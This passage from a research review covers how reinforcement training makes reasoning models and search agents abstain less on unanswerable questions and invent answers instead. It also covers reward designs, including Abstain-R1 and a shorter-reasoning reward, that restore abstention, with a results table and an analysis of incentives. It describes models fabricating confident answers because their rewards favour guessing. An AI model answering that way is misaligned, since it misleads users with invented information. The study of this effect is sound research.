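Their finding that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average is based on only two of these models, both of which had learned by imitation. They also found that allowing more reasoning tokens raised accuracy but generally lowered abstention further.

DeepSeek-R1, which did learn through reinforcement learning, shows the same pattern. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) compared it with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family, on three sets of unanswerable questions. R1 abstained less often than V3 on all three (52% against 58%, 9% against 31%, and 64% against 72%).

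In 2025 Linxin Song, Taiwei Shi and Jieyu Zhao named this effect the "hallucination tax" of reinforcement fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues summarize the study as finding that standard training sharply reduced refusals on synthetic unanswerable mathematics problems and led the models to invent answers. Song, Shi and Zhao also built the dataset that Liu and colleagues took their problems from.

Yang, Zeng and Li measured the same effect in search agents. They took questions answerable from Wikipedia and hid the passages containing the answers, so that "I don't know" became the right reply. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions before training. After 100 steps of training on answerable questions, with rewards only for correct answers, it abstained on 3–14% across three runs. This is the clearest evidence of the effect in a search agent because it compares the same model on the same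 test before and after training.

### Reasoning models, ordinary models and people

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reasoning models with people, and several of the models with their ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The questions came from AbstentionBench and from grade-school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly. Overall, the ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering correctly.

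People were better at abstaining than every reasoning model. They spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models' reasoning was at least as long on unanswerable questions and probably longer. The models usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept reasoning anyway.

The people and the models weren't tested in quite the same way. The 83 people in the analysis had seen an example of each kind of question, and they chose between two buttons, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to abstain in their own words, although their prompt warned that information might be missing. A button that names the problem makes it easier to notice, so the format may explain part of the gap between people and models. The comparison between reasoning and ordinary models doesn't have this weakness.

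### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Because the models kept going after they had found the gap, Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reward that discourages it. If the reasoning has $n$ sentences and sentence $k$ is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

$$0.5 + 0.5\times\text{correct} - 0.5\times\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a proper abstention and 0 otherwise. A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 and abstains at once earns 1. If it abstains after 30 more sentences, it earns 0.625.

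Four reasoning models were trained on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. Afterwards, they abstained on unanswerable questions more often, by an average of 17.5 percentage points according to the paper's results section (the abstract gives 14.7%). Their reasoning became 44% shorter, and their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

The title overstates how much shorter reasoning contributes to better abstention. Abstention also improved significantly when the reward depended only on correctness. In that case, accuracy fell by just 2 points, but the reasoning stayed almost as long as before. A plain penalty on length improved abstention too, but accuracy fell by 9 points. The common factor is a training set in which abstaining is often the right answer. The new reward adds efficiency without much loss of accuracy.

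### Rewarding the model for saying what is missing

"I don't know" doesn't help a user who has forgotten to supply a number. Liang and colleagues therefore trained Abstain-R1, a model with three billion parameters, to abstain and then name the missing information. The model first imitated about 4,600 worked examples, then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, it received a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing, as judged by a small language model. On an answerable problem, it received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for "I don't know".

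The table gives their results on a test that includes several subjects besides mathematics.

| Model | Correct, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Abstained, unanswerable | Abstained and named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Without the reward for naming the gap | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
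| Without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

The unanswerable training questions account for most of the improvement. Removing them cut abstention on unanswerable test questions to 4.4%, below the model's starting rate. Removing the reward for naming what was missing made only a small difference. Abstention on unanswerable questions also rose by about 10 points on each of two test sets that the researchers hadn't used in training.

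This reward is almost the reverse of an error penalty on problems that have an answer. There, a wrong answer beats "I don't know" by a full point, so a model that knew a problem was answerable should always guess, however hard the problem. A model that isn't sure has to weigh the chance $u$ that no answer exists against its success rate $p$ if one does. If it can correctly name the gap, abstaining pays more when

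$$u > \frac{1+p}{2+p}.$$

The right side is 0.5 when $p$ is 0 and 0.67 when $p$ is 1, so the decision depends mostly on whether the question looks answerable and only slightly on difficulty. Tsvilodub and colleagues' reward gives no incentive to abstain on hard problems either, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer on those problems.

### Does practice on hard problems help with unanswerable ones?

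No study seems to have trained a model under an error penalty on answerable problems alone, then compared how often it and a matched λ = 0 model abstain on unanswerable ones. The run without unanswerable questions in the table above is not a direct test of whether abstention carries over, because its reward discouraged abstention and did not penalise errors.

Yang, Zeng and Li came closest to testing whether abstention carries over to unanswerable questions. They took the published AWA-RL agent, which had been trained with rewards for abstaining on answerable questions, and ran it on questions whose evidence they had hidden. It never abstained. But they allowed only four searches, while Zhang and colleagues had trained it with up to 20 turns. In the half of the test that Yang, Zeng and Li audited, about 60% of the attempts ended with the agent asking for a fifth search, 14% ran out of space,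 and 27% gave a wrong answer. Under these conditions the agent also abstained on at most 1.1% of ordinary questions, far below the rates Zhang and colleagues report. The test conditions apparently suppressed abstention on both kinds of question, so the result is weak evidence about how the agent treats unanswerable ones.

Some evidence suggests that an error penalty helps when training also includes unanswerable questions. Yang, Zeng and Li hid the evidence for some training questions, rewarded abstention on those, and subtracted λ from the reward for a wrong answer to any question. As they raised λ from 0 to 0.2, abstention on test questions with hidden evidence rose from 31% to 45%, while accuracy with the evidence available fell from 25% to 21%. Some of the extra abstention may be general caution. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with their full method abstained on 38% of questions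 with hidden evidence, but also on 28% of the same questions with the evidence available.

Transfer in the opposite direction, from unanswerable questions to answerable ones, has better support. Zhang and colleagues mixed unanswerable questions into the training of agents that hadn't gone through the imitation stage, and gave no special reward for abstaining on answerable questions. When 20% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent abstained on 29% of answerable test questions. It gave 24 fewer wrong answers per hundred than an agent trained without unanswerable questions and only 5 fewer correct ones, so it mostly abstained where it would otherwise have been wrong. It abstained most on MuSiQue, the hardest collection, and least on HotpotQA, the easiest.

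The result was sensitive to the training setup. With 30% unanswerable questions, the agent abstained on 52% of the test and lost 17 correct answers per hundred. Agents that had gone through the imitation stage hardly abstained, even with 30% unanswerable questions. Still, the 20% run suggests that the two kinds of abstention can rely on a common signal, such as repeated searches that find nothing useful.

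Practice on hard problems may therefore help a model abstain on unanswerable questions where its reasoning visibly runs into trouble, but nobody has shown that it does. It seems unlikely to help when the model fills in missing information without noticing. A trainer who needs the model to abstain on both hard and unanswerable questions should include both kinds in training and keep the penalty for wrong answers on the answerable ones.
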